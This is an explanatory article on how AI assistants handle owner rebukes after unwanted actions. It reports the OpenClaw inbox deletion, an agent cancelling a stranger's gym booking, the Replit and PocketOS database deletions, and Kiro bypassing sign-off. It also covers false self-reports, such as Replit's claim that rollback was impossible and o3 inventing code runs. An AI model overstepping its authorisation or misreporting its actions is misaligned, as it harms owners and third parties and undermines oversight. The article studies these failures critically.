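# How AI assistants should learn from user rebuke after unwanted autonomous actions

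## Unwanted actions, rebukes and the ways an assistant can change

A personal AI assistant is software, built around a language model, that acts for one person, its owner, through that person's own accounts. It reads and sends mail, moves appointments, makes payments and edits files. The owner gives it instructions in everyday language, which often leave much unsaid. As a result, the assistant sometimes takes unwanted actions, which are things it does on its own initiative or beyond its instructions that the owner would not have approved. A rebuke is the owner's objection to such an action, whatever its tone or clarity. It contains information about what the owner wants, but it can be short, angry and vague, and someone or something has to use it to change the assistant's behaviour without also removing the help the owner valued.

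### The deleted inbox

In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It had sorted a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes the screenshots she posted. At 6:00 in the evening she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the assistant kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. None of her messages halted it (the word "stop" on its own reportedly does, but she never sent that), so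 she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

Afterwards she asked the assistant whether it remembered her instruction. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply, which began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The assistant said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, apologized, promised it would not happen again, and said that a file named MEMORY.md now contained a "hard rule". The rule required it to show its plan and get explicit approval before executing, and barred autonomous bulk operations on email, messages, calendar or anything else external.

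All of this rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) allowed that none of it may be real. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, adds no confirmation because its summary is labelled "AI generated".

The cause is less well supported than the events. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic summarising of a long conversation to fit the text a model can read at once, and that her instruction was lost in the summary. The summary would settle the matter, but none of these accounts quotes it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her reply to someone who suggested another possible cause, leftover instructions to "be proactive". She said she had deleted all she could find beforehand, but might have missed some and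 had not worked that part out. The assistant's "Yes, I remember" is weak evidence for or against compaction, because Yue's question had just restated the instruction and a model can produce that answer from the question alone.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a similar case, also based on the owner's account. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, said that after OpenClaw got access to his messages, it sent more than 500 to him and his wife and spammed other contacts.

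### How often assistants overstep

Measuring how often assistants exceed their authorisation requires a controlled test. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill ran one in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They started with 44 documented cases in which an assistant went beyond what its user had authorised, rebuilt them as tasks in a simulated environment, and varied them to produce 286 tasks. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

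Each task has three written parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user has not authorised. A run counts as overstepping if the assistant performs at least one listed action, regardless of whether it completes the task or causes harm. In one task, the user wants a programming error diagnosed and allows the assistant to consult a forum. The assistant finds the right fix, but while looking for it posts a reply containing the user's sensitive code, so the run counts as both a success and an overstep. The simulation never blocks a forbidden action, so the test measures whether the assistant refrains from it unprompted.

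By this definition, the assistants overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. The rate among completed runs was 19.1%, so completing a task did not indicate that the assistant had followed its instructions. More reasoning did not help (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an urgent item next to the assigned one, led to more overstepping than planted malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6%). Assistants that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. However, the "user" was another model following a script, and Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting the difference as causal.

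The design does not support their further claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond the authorisation. Every task is based on a known failure and has a temptation built into it, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious material. Tasks picked at random would presumably contain fewer traps. In other respects the count may be too low, because it misses any overstep that is not on a task's list, and runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, too short for problems that build up over days or across sessions. The team did not test OpenClaw. The number is best read as a measure of how often current models overstep when it is easy and tempting, and it is far from zero for every system tested.

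### How an assistant runs

The model is the central component, a very large set of fixed numbers that takes in text and puts out text. It retains nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software, often called a harness, must supply text containing whatever should influence the output each time. The harness also provides tools, which are functions the model can call by name. OpenClaw's tools include functions for reading and writing files, running commands on the computer, searching the web and operating a browser.

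The assistant works in a loop. The harness sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool to use and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model writes to the owner instead of calling another tool. Sorting an inbox can take many rounds, and the owner may not see any of them.

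An approval step is a point in this loop where the harness holds an action until the owner allows it. Yue's instruction only asked the model to wait for approval. This is much weaker, because it works only if the instruction is in the model's context and the model follows it.

The text has a maximum length. *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by OpenClaw maintainer VelvetShark, uses a limit of 200,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Instructions, conversation and every email the assistant opens count toward this limit. Near the limit, compaction replaces the older part of the text with a summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also have a model write such summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

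What survives depends on the summary. In the experiments in *RECAP* (2026), the model is asked to write a "handoff summary" for another agent, covering progress and decisions, constraints, remaining steps and necessary data. The harness keeps the original task and the latest step word for word, but an instruction given halfway through survives only if the model happens to include it. Yue's instruction came halfway through, while the assistant was already archiving mail from other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. VelvetShark says OpenClaw leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens of a conversation untouched. A large inbox could easily have pushed her instruction out of that range.

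Experiments show that this kind of loss happens. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a smaller case with the same sequence. A user asks for deletion suggestions and says not to act yet. The summary drops that condition and recasts the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and the assistant deletes ten emails. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, though nobody has verified it.

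The usual remedy is memory, which is text kept in files outside the model. The harness shows this text to the model again in later sessions. OpenClaw reloads MEMORY.md from disk, so compaction does not alter it. The harness also prompts the model to save important notes shortly before compaction, but a single large tool result can exceed the limit before that prompt runs.

### Four places where a rebuke can take effect

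A rebuke can alter what an assistant does by way of the current conversation, stored memory, permission settings or the model's training.

| Place | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text the model reads next | Until the session ends or compaction drops it | The owner writes it; the harness determines what stays |
| Stored memory | A file that the harness loads in later sessions | Until someone edits or deletes it | The owner, and usually the assistant too |
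| Permission settings | Which actions the harness runs, holds or blocks | Until someone changes the setting | The owner, within the options the developer offers |
| Model training | The numbers that make up the model | As long as that model stays in use, and perhaps in its successors | The developer |

An assistant can change most quickly through the conversation, because the rebuke becomes part of the model's next input and nobody has to do anything further. But most rebukes are about how to work and what to leave alone, and compaction tends to drop such instructions.

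Corrections saved to memory last longer. VelvetShark recommends a standing instruction to write every correction into MEMORY.md as a rule, and Yue's assistant did much the same. A lasting rule is a stored instruction like this, drawn from a rebuke and meant for later tasks. It is still only text, so the model may not follow it, and OpenClaw cuts off any file beyond 20,000 characters unless the owner raises the limit. Old rules can also do damage. One of the pressures that Zhang and colleagues built into their tasks is an expired directive that still seems to apply.

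The harness enforces permission settings, so they don't depend on how the model interprets anything, but they are coarse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, with categories for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. The first three categories each included both actions that the day's goals required and actions that went beyond them. An owner who requires approval for all outgoing messages will catch the unwanted ones but will also have to approve every message they wanted.

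Training affects the most users and is the least responsive to any one of them. A developer may gather complaints from many users and adjust the next version of the model, but a user who complains has the same model until that version is released. The new version then changes the assistant for everyone, including people who would have welcomed the action that others objected to.

The promise to Yue that it would not happen again therefore looks rather weak. Its only lasting support was a line in a file. The reply did not mention any change to the permission settings, and an apology does not change the model.

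### What a rebuke leaves open

After a rebuke, an assistant has to decide what to say now, what to change, and when to ask first in future. It should answer these questions separately, because a good reply can accompany a bad rule, and a rule against one action doesn't cover the next action that nobody has foreseen. Yue's assistant answered all three together, and its new rule went well beyond her complaint. She had objected to deletions in an inbox, but the rule covered her messages and calendar, and its first half, read literally, requires approval for every task, however small. Even an assistant that judges sensibly when to ask may not do so. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when they are acting than their own judgments suggest they should.

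In a hypothetical example, an assistant with access to its owner's calendar and messages sees that a work call clashes with a dinner the owner has planned with her sister Anna. Without being asked, it texts Anna to move the dinner. The owner finds out and writes, "Are you kidding me? Don't you ever do that again."

Zhang and colleagues' definition of an overstep does not require harm, so texting Anna could count as one even if she was happy to change the day. So something undoubtedly went wrong. But the owner's first sentence shows only that she is angry, and the meaning of the second depends on what "that" refers to. The table applies four things the owner could mean to each of three later situations, in which the assistant could again act without asking.

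| What "that" could mean | Anna texts to ask where the dinner is. May the assistant answer? | Two work meetings clash. May it email a colleague to move one? | A work call clashes with dinner with a friend. May it shift the restaurant booking online, messaging nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting Anna | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing to anyone in the owner's name unasked | No | No | Yes |
| Moving family or friends to make room for work | Yes | Yes | No |
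| Changing any plan unasked | Yes | No | No |

All four rows fit the owner's words, but no two agree. They differ in scope, the set of future situations to which a lasting rule applies. If an assistant picks the wrong row, weeks may pass before a case exposes the mistake, and by then the owner will think she has already dealt with the problem.

"Ever" is also unclear. Taken literally, it forbids the action even with the owner's consent, though she may only want the assistant to check with her first. She also hasn't said what to do about Anna, who still has the text. The owner might want the assistant to send a second message withdrawing the first, or she might see that as repeating what she just told it never to do again.

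## Stopping, repairing and reporting what was done

The text to Anna is the effect the owner knows about. There may be others on the way, such as a change to the restaurant booking that the assistant means to make once Anna replies. So before anyone works out what the rebuke meant, the assistant and its harness have some urgent work to do, in this order:

1. Halt the running task.
2. Hold everything queued, including scheduled messages, jobs set for later and automatic replies.
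3. Read the action log, which is the harness's own record of every tool call and its result.
4. List every effect, including those on other people.
5. Say which effects someone can still reverse, who could do it, and until when.
6. Offer the repair and wait for an answer.

Steps three to five can be done with read-only tools. A cautiously designed harness would disable the tools that send, delete or pay as soon as the owner tells the assistant to stop, and restore them when she answers. The assistant should work from the log because compaction may have replaced the relevant part of the conversation with a summary.

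Queued work is easy to miss because nobody can see it happening. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases by what went wrong between the system and the people around it. In one, an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and queued instructions to move funds. Nobody noticed them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Although this was an attack rather than an overstep by the agent, an owner who halts only the task she can see can miss queued work in the same way.

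The list of effects has to be specific. After a run like Chris Boyd's, with more than 500 messages, the owner needs the recipients, wording and times to decide whom to call, so "I sent some texts" is useless. Some effects continue after the assistant has stopped. An Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and halting the bot did not recall those already on the road.

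### Why a typed "stop" can fail

If the owner types "stop" while a tool is running, the model can't read the message until the harness next calls it, and when that happens depends on how the developer built the harness.

Some harnesses hold new messages until the current task ends. In an inbox clean-up, the last email may already be gone by then. Others insert the message before the next model call, so the model reads it along with the original request and the tool results. The model will probably stop, but nothing forces it to. A reliable harness recognises a stop command and cancels the run itself, without relying on the model.

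A single tool call can do a lot of damage. For example, an assistant can write one command that loops through a mailbox and deletes everything older than a week. Cancelling the run prevents the next call but leaves that command running, so the harness must also kill any process the tool has started. But it cannot take back a request that another company's server has already accepted.

The owner also needs to reach the stop control from wherever she gives instructions. Yue could not do this from her phone. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents of failed attempts to stop a system, override it or hand over to a human. People who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. In one case, the police entered a flat and unplugged a smart speaker that was playing music at 2 a.m.

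In another 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to prevent its effect, and in 54 of these the system was working largely on its own. A coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. No stop button helps at that speed. The protection has to come earlier, through an approval step or an access key that doesn't permit deletion. (The counts describe incidents that became public, so they don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use.)

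Disconnecting an assistant from an account may also fail to stop it from using data it has already copied. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page records a complaint from Claire Vo, a company founder, that Instinct, a personal assistant, summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. It had kept copies for searching, and the last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection, so there is no confirmation that it still had access to her mailbox. To stop an assistant completely, its owner has to disconnect the account, cancel scheduled jobs and delete stored copies.

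### When the assistant cannot undo the action

The changes an assistant has made remain after it stops, and a case from Melbourne shows how little it may be able to do about them. In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works in AI, was using OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The case became widely known in August, when ABC News in Australia reported it.

The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that the assistant found poor checks on who could do what in the gym's booking software and booked classes well before they were due to open. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether he could move up. The assistant then tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) quotes what the assistant told him: "it actually went through. So you've moved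 from #4 to #3 already."

Bird told the assistant to reverse the change. It replied that it couldn't add the person back, and that they would have to rejoin at the end of the list. It apologized and promised to use a dry run next time, a trial that changes nothing.

All of this depends on Bird's account. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republishes a BBC report, adds that he has deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview.

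The assistant described the cancellation as a test, but it ran the test on a real person's booking. It should have checked whether it could restore the booking before cancelling it. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was* suggests that owners add a line to their prompts forbidding changes to other people's bookings and any irreversible action without permission. The rule about other people's bookings would have covered this case, if the model had followed it. The rule about irreversible actions would have worked only if the assistant had first looked for a way to undo the cancellation, and there is no sign that it did.

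The assistant also said it had "no way to restore" the person. It had no tool for the job, but someone at the gym could presumably have restored the place by hand if they knew whose it was. Bird did ask the assistant to write a security report and alert the gym to the flaw, but that is different from asking staff to reinstate a member. It is unclear from these accounts whether the person got the place back. In a better report, the assistant would have told Bird who might be able to reverse the removal and what they would need to know. It could also have offered to cancel the early bookings, which were in his own name.

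Other assistants have destroyed what they would have needed to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's coding tool Antigravity, while clearing one project's cache, ran a command that wiped the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. They conclude that an operation can be undone only if it preserves whatever is needed to reverse it. Developers therefore have to make undo possible in advance. They can give the assistant a tool that moves mail to the trash but not one that deletes it permanently, hold outgoing messages in an outbox for a few minutes, and save the old version of a calendar entry before changing it.

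Trashing an email is easily confused with permanently deleting it. Wang and colleagues say the emails in Yue's case were irreversibly deleted, but her assistant reported that it had trashed or archived them, and Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

### Undoing at once or asking first

When a repair is possible, the assistant has to decide whether to make it immediately. An unrequested repair is a second autonomous action by the same model that misjudged the first. But delay can also do harm, since a waiting list keeps moving and a leaked file keeps spreading.

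Repairing before the owner answers makes sense when *D* is greater than *p* × *R*, where *D* is the harm from waiting for her answer, *R* is the harm from a repair she doesn't want, and *p* is the probability that she doesn't want it. For example, if the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that she will object, and an unwanted repair would waste an hour of her time, the repair is worth making at once only if waiting would waste more than six minutes.

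The weak point is *p*. The assistant has just shown that it can't estimate reliably what this owner wants, and an estimate of 10% from such a source could easily be wrong by a factor of five. A fixed test is safer, even though it will sometimes be too cautious. Under this test, the assistant repairs without asking only if all of the following hold:

- The repair puts things back as they were, and the owner could reverse it in turn.
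- Waiting for her answer would make the harm permanent or clearly worse.
- The repair neither contacts nor affects anyone else.

If any condition is not met, the assistant prepares the repair and asks the owner before making it. If time is short, it contacts her through the fastest channel and tells her the deadline.

| What the assistant did | Would the repair put everything back? | Does waiting do harm? | Would the repair involve anyone else? | What it should do now |
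|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 300 emails to the trash | Yes | Not for weeks | No | Offer to restore them |
| Made a private photo folder public | Yes, unless someone has already opened it | Yes, anyone could open it | No | Make it private again, then report |
| Removed a stranger from a waiting list | Not with its own tools | Yes, the class may fill | Yes | Ask immediately whether to contact the gym |
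| Texted Anna | No, she may have read it | A little | Yes | Offer a second text for approval |

Closing the photo folder restores its previous setting exactly, and the owner can reopen it with one click. Closing it can't undo visits that have already happened, but the first condition concerns only what the assistant changed, so the assistant should report any visits as a separate effect.

The test is harder to apply in the gym case. Bird should at least see the message to the gym before the assistant sends it, even though the stranger has done nothing wrong, loses out with every hour that Bird doesn't answer, and would surely want the assistant to write straight away. The message would tell a business, in Bird's name, that his software had exploited a flaw in its system, and he might face consequences that the assistant can't foresee. After this incident, the Australian Signals Directorate,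 a government agency that deals with cyber security, recommended that a human review and approve an assistant's actions, which would include repairs, particularly where other users may be involved (ASD, 2026).

The conflict is less common than it may seem, because an owner who has just sent a rebuke is usually still at her phone, and asking her takes a minute. Acting without asking her is mainly justified when the damage is growing by the second, or when the assistant discovers the mistake before she does.

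The text to Anna fails the test on two counts. Some messaging apps let the sender withdraw a text for a short time, but Anna may have read it already, and a message that disappears could worry her more than the original. Any correction would also be another message to her. Waiting does little harm unless the dinner is tonight, so the assistant should draft a correction but not send it. It can check whether Anna has replied, because reading changes nothing. If she has, it should show the owner her reply and not answer it.

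### Whether the owner can believe the report

The owner will base these decisions on the assistant's account, which can be false about what the assistant did, why it did it, or whether the action is reversible.

Suppose an assistant signs in to a website and tells its owner that it used a saved session, when it actually read a login code from her email. The difference matters because a saved session is access that was already open, while a login code is meant to confirm that she is the one signing in. She shouldn't have to press the assistant to admit this, since opening an email is a tool call and a proper log would contain it.

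A log is less useful for explaining why an assistant acted than for showing what it did. Matt Smith, an investor, received 72 eggs in November 2026 after his assistant filled a supermarket cart and he checked out. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes the exchange from a screenshot Smith posted. The assistant first gave a good answer, correctly stating that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and saying it could find no note explaining why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, it replied, "Then I added them without any reason."

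This last statement has no more support than the guess before it, even though it sounds humble. Something in the text the model was given, or in its training, led to four cartons of eggs. The missing note means that nobody recorded the cause, so the accurate answer was still "I don't know".

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database during a freeze on all changes and reported having done so "without permission", according to Wang and colleagues. Jason Lemkin, the founder who was using it, wrote on X that it also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Had he believed the assistant, he would have given up on data he could still recover. An admission of guilt can make the rest of a report seem candid, even when it includes a false claim about recovery, as this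 one did.

### What experiments show about models' explanations

To test whether an explanation is true, a researcher needs to know the real cause of the behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

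In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded picking a marked wrong answer. The models learned to exploit this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from.

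Models have some access to their own earlier states. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes planting the internal pattern for a concept, such as "bread", in a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the pattern for that word earlier, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it.

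That experiment comes closest to an owner asking "why did you do that?" The model's answer seems to draw on its actual earlier processing, but it can be false and still come with a plausible story. The model can draw on that processing only while the earlier text is still in its context. After compaction, or in a new session, it relies on a summary or a log, much as an outsider would.

AI models have also given false accounts of their actions. Transluce, a research organisation, described an OpenAI model in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025) that claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool to do so. When users challenged its results, it often defended the claim by making up further details, such as saying it had copied the number incorrectly.

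It is unclear how much of this applies to a personal assistant. The hint experiments used exam questions and examined reasoning written before the answer, whereas an owner asks for an explanation afterwards. Current models may also do better than the ones tested. But an owner cannot check a stated motive, and even a model that mentioned the true cause two times in three would often mislead her, so it seems wise to treat any explanation from an assistant as a hypothesis.

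### A rule for reports

The assistant should tell the owner which of its statements come from the log, which are inferences, and what it doesn't know. "I texted Anna at 2:12" comes from the log if the log contains the tool call that sent it. "She has probably seen it" is an inference. The assistant usually doesn't know why it sent the text, but it can point to an instruction that may have contributed, as long as it calls this a guess.

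An assistant should say what it tried in order to undo an action, what happened, and who else might be able to undo it, rather than claim that the action can't be undone. Under this rule, Replit's assistant could have reported a failed rollback if it had attempted one, but not that rollback was impossible.

The log records that the messaging service accepted a text, and perhaps that the text was delivered, but not what Anna did next. It may also miss commands that started other commands. It is useful as a check only if the assistant can't edit it, so the harness should store it out of the model's reach. Better still, the harness could insert the relevant log entries into the report, so the model would write only the parts that require judgment.

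None of this requires a long message. An angry owner wants to know what happened and what she has to do, so those come first and the speculation about causes comes last. Whether to add an apology is a separate matter. For the dinner, supposing that the log contains the details below, the report could read:

> I've stopped, and I won't contact Anna again unless you tell me to. At 2:12 today, without being asked, I texted her from your number: "Something's come up at work on Thursday. Could we do dinner on Friday instead?" The log shows the text was delivered, but she hasn't replied, and I don't know whether she has read it. I sent no other messages about this. Dinner is still in your calendar for Thursday at 7, and I haven't changed the restaurant booking. I was going to move it once Anna answered, but I've cancelled that step. Your work call on Thursday still overlaps with dinner, and I've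 left it alone. I can't reliably take the text back. If you like, I can send her this: "Please ignore my last message. Thursday at 7 is still on." You may prefer to call her yourself. I have no record of why I texted her without checking with you. I may have taken your saved instruction to "sort out calendar clashes early" as permission, but that's a guess.

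## Whether to apologise, and what an apology should contain

The report on the text to Anna contains no apology. Language models apologise readily, so a developer would have to leave one out on purpose, and the owner might find the omission cold. But Yue's assistant and Bird's both apologised, and neither apology restored anything. Whether an assistant should apologise depends on what apologies do for people and how much of that an apology from a machine can do.

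### What a full apology contains

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the most meaningful kind. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz measure chatbots against this list. Smith means the list as a benchmark, so an apology can lack several features and still be genuine. The table sorts the features into four groups and gives a judgement on each for an assistant with tools and a log.

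| Group | Feature of a full apology | Could an assistant meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | It gives an accurate record of what happened | Yes, from the log |
| Facts | It names each harm and doesn't hide a large one behind a small one | Partly, because some harms are out of its sight |
| Facts | It names the principle that makes the act wrong | In words, and not always correctly |
| Facts | It reaches the person wronged | Yes, if that is the owner |
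| Responsibility | It accepts responsibility | It can admit the act, but whether it can bear blame is disputed |
| Responsibility | It comes from the party who is to blame | Doubtful, since people built the assistant and set it up |
| Responsibility | Both sides hold the principle in question | Doubtful |
| Responsibility | It treats the person wronged as a moral agent | In form, by leaving decisions to her |
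| Feeling | It expresses unconditional regret | It can write the words, with no known regret behind them |
| Feeling | The speaker means it | Nobody can check |
| Feeling | The speaker feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy | Nobody can check |
| Reform | It commits the speaker to reform and redress | Partly, if something outside the model changes |

A bank's recorded apology for a delay has perhaps two of these features, since it acknowledges the delay and reaches the caller. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology. An assistant can give a better account of the facts, but a good report to the owner already includes that.

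Anna may have been wronged too, because she received a message in her sister's name that her sister never wrote. An apology to the owner doesn't reach her, and the assistant can't apologise to her without sending another text that nobody asked for.

### The argument that a chatbot cannot apologise

Magnus and colleagues claim more than that chatbots fall short of Smith's ideal. Their argument runs roughly like this:

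1. Apologising is an act. A person who says "I apologise" does something by saying it, much as an umpire does in calling a play.
2. The act requires first-person attitudes, because the speaker has to regret something as their own doing.
3. A chatbot writes "I" because people do so throughout its training text. Echoing their sentences doesn't give it beliefs about itself.
4. Apologies repair relationships between parties who recognise each other as moral agents, able to answer for their conduct and deliberately change it.
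5. A chatbot has no intentions, makes no plans and keeps up no long-term relationships, so it can't be such a party.
6. Its output therefore has the wording of an apology but at most the weight of a rote one.

The third step is open to dispute. Magnus and colleagues are not persuaded that language models have states somewhat like beliefs, but they cite philosophers who think so. Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts also suggest that a model has some access to its own earlier states, though such access falls far short of regret.

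The fifth step has become outdated faster. It relies partly on the fact that many chatbots lose everything when the user closes the window, whereas OpenClaw keeps files and can work for the same owner for months. Magnus and colleagues anticipate this objection and write that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement doesn't show that the apology expressed a change of heart. That seems right, but an owner may not need a change of heart, because she mostly wants to know whether the assistant will text her sister again.

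### Who takes the blame when a machine says sorry

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, argues that a robot's apology can shift blame away from the developers and operators who could have prevented the failure. On Kureha's account, to apologise is to admit that one did the act, that it was wrong and that one is responsible for it. Current robots cannot be responsible for anything, since they lack the necessary control and knowledge, and punishing them would be pointless. Yet people do assign some responsibility to machines, and a well-timed apology probably encourages this. It may also lead users to trust a machine that nobody has improved.

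His main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted hate speech after malicious users goaded it. Microsoft apologised and admitted that it had not tested the system adequately against such abuse. An apology from Tay would have obscured that admission.

Kureha argues that a robot's apology can influence users' behaviour even if they treat it as fiction and know that nobody is really sorry. Kureha also doubts that users see it purely as fiction, because people assign robots some responsibility even when researchers ask them outright.

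Kureha still does not propose banning apologies by machines. When the android Erica mishears someone and says sorry, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. People also apologise for things that were not their fault, and some businesses supply stand-ins who apologise for a fee. He would therefore decide case by case, based on how badly the people behind the machine were at fault and how far the listener believes the machine is to blame.

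By that standard, the text to Anna is closer to Erica than to Tay, but some agents' failures are closer to Tay. Wang and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Someone had set up that access, so even if the agent apologised well, the affected customers would still need to hear from Amazon.

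### Reasons to say sorry anyway

A machine's apology might be useful even if it isn't genuine. Some philosophers defend chatbots' statements in this way. A chatbot that gives a train time may not be asserting anything, but users can treat the output as testimony and check it against the timetable. Similarly, a quasi-apology would be output that users treat as an apology.

Magnus and colleagues reject the parallel. They argue that pretending a chatbot testifies directs attention to the world, as talk of Orion's belt helps a friend find a patch of sky, whereas pretending it apologises directs attention only to an imaginary person inside the chatbot. They allow one exception, for a system that would apologise more for grave mistakes than for small ones and decline to apologise when it had made none, because the user could learn something from its apologies.

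Ordinary politeness is another reason to apologise, though a modest one. Magnus and colleagues grant that rote apologies have some value as a ritual, but add that one can be insulting after serious harm. A single "sorry" takes the owner a second to read, which is roughly in proportion to the harm when the dinner can still go ahead.

The strongest reason comes from the last row of the table. Nobody can inspect an assistant's remorse, but an owner can check a memory file or a permission setting. Magnus and colleagues suggest that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. For an assistant, a credible signal would be a change that the owner can see and reverse, though whether such changes last is a separate problem. Most of the value is in the change and would remain even if the developer removed the word "sorry".

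### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested three types of chatbot apology in *Who's Sorry Now*. They recruited 195 people online, set aside 20 as a pilot and excluded 13 for failed attention checks or poor answers, leaving 162. For the experiment, the team, which also included Magnus and D'Cruz, treated the chatbot's words as an apology if they would count as one when a person said them sincerely.

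Participants read short conversations in which a chatbot made an error and a fictional user, Alice, pointed it out. The errors were a wrong reservation time, a suggestion that Alice consider nursing or teaching when she liked problem solving, and a citation to an article that didn't exist. Participants then chose between two apologies, both followed by the same correction.

The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a time zone the chatbot had overlooked or biases in its training data. The empathic one opened with "I'm so sorry" and described the effect on Alice, such as the time she might have wasted on a false citation. Each participant judged all three pairs of apologies for each of the three errors.

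| Error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three pairs |
| Gender-biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Across all errors, participants preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. After the biased advice, some participants read the explanation as an excuse that blamed the training data. After the invented citation, the preference for explanatory over rote apologies (p = 0.040) missed the significance threshold of about 0.017, which the team had set to allow for multiple comparisons.

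About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Among those who chose the rote one, 61% liked that it was short and direct. People who scored high on wanting to understand and control a chatbot tended to prefer explanations, while those who enjoyed chatting with chatbots tended to prefer empathy. An owner who has just discovered a text she never wrote probably cares about control, although the study included no one in her position.

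These errors were in answers, not in actions such as emailing a stranger or deleting a file. The next line could restore anything Alice lost, and she always ended the conversation satisfied. Participants only imagined being her. The researchers also deliberately left out cases in which the repair fails, where an apology matters most.

The design is also limited because all three versions contained the word "sorry". The experiment therefore shows what people like to see added to that word, but not whether they want it at all.

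Participants liked causal explanations best, but the researchers supplied plausible ones. A real assistant often doesn't know why it acted and may invent a reason, which would probably score well in such a study but would still mislead the owner. The assistant can meet some of the demand for an explanation by using its log to describe in detail what happened.

### When the failures repeat

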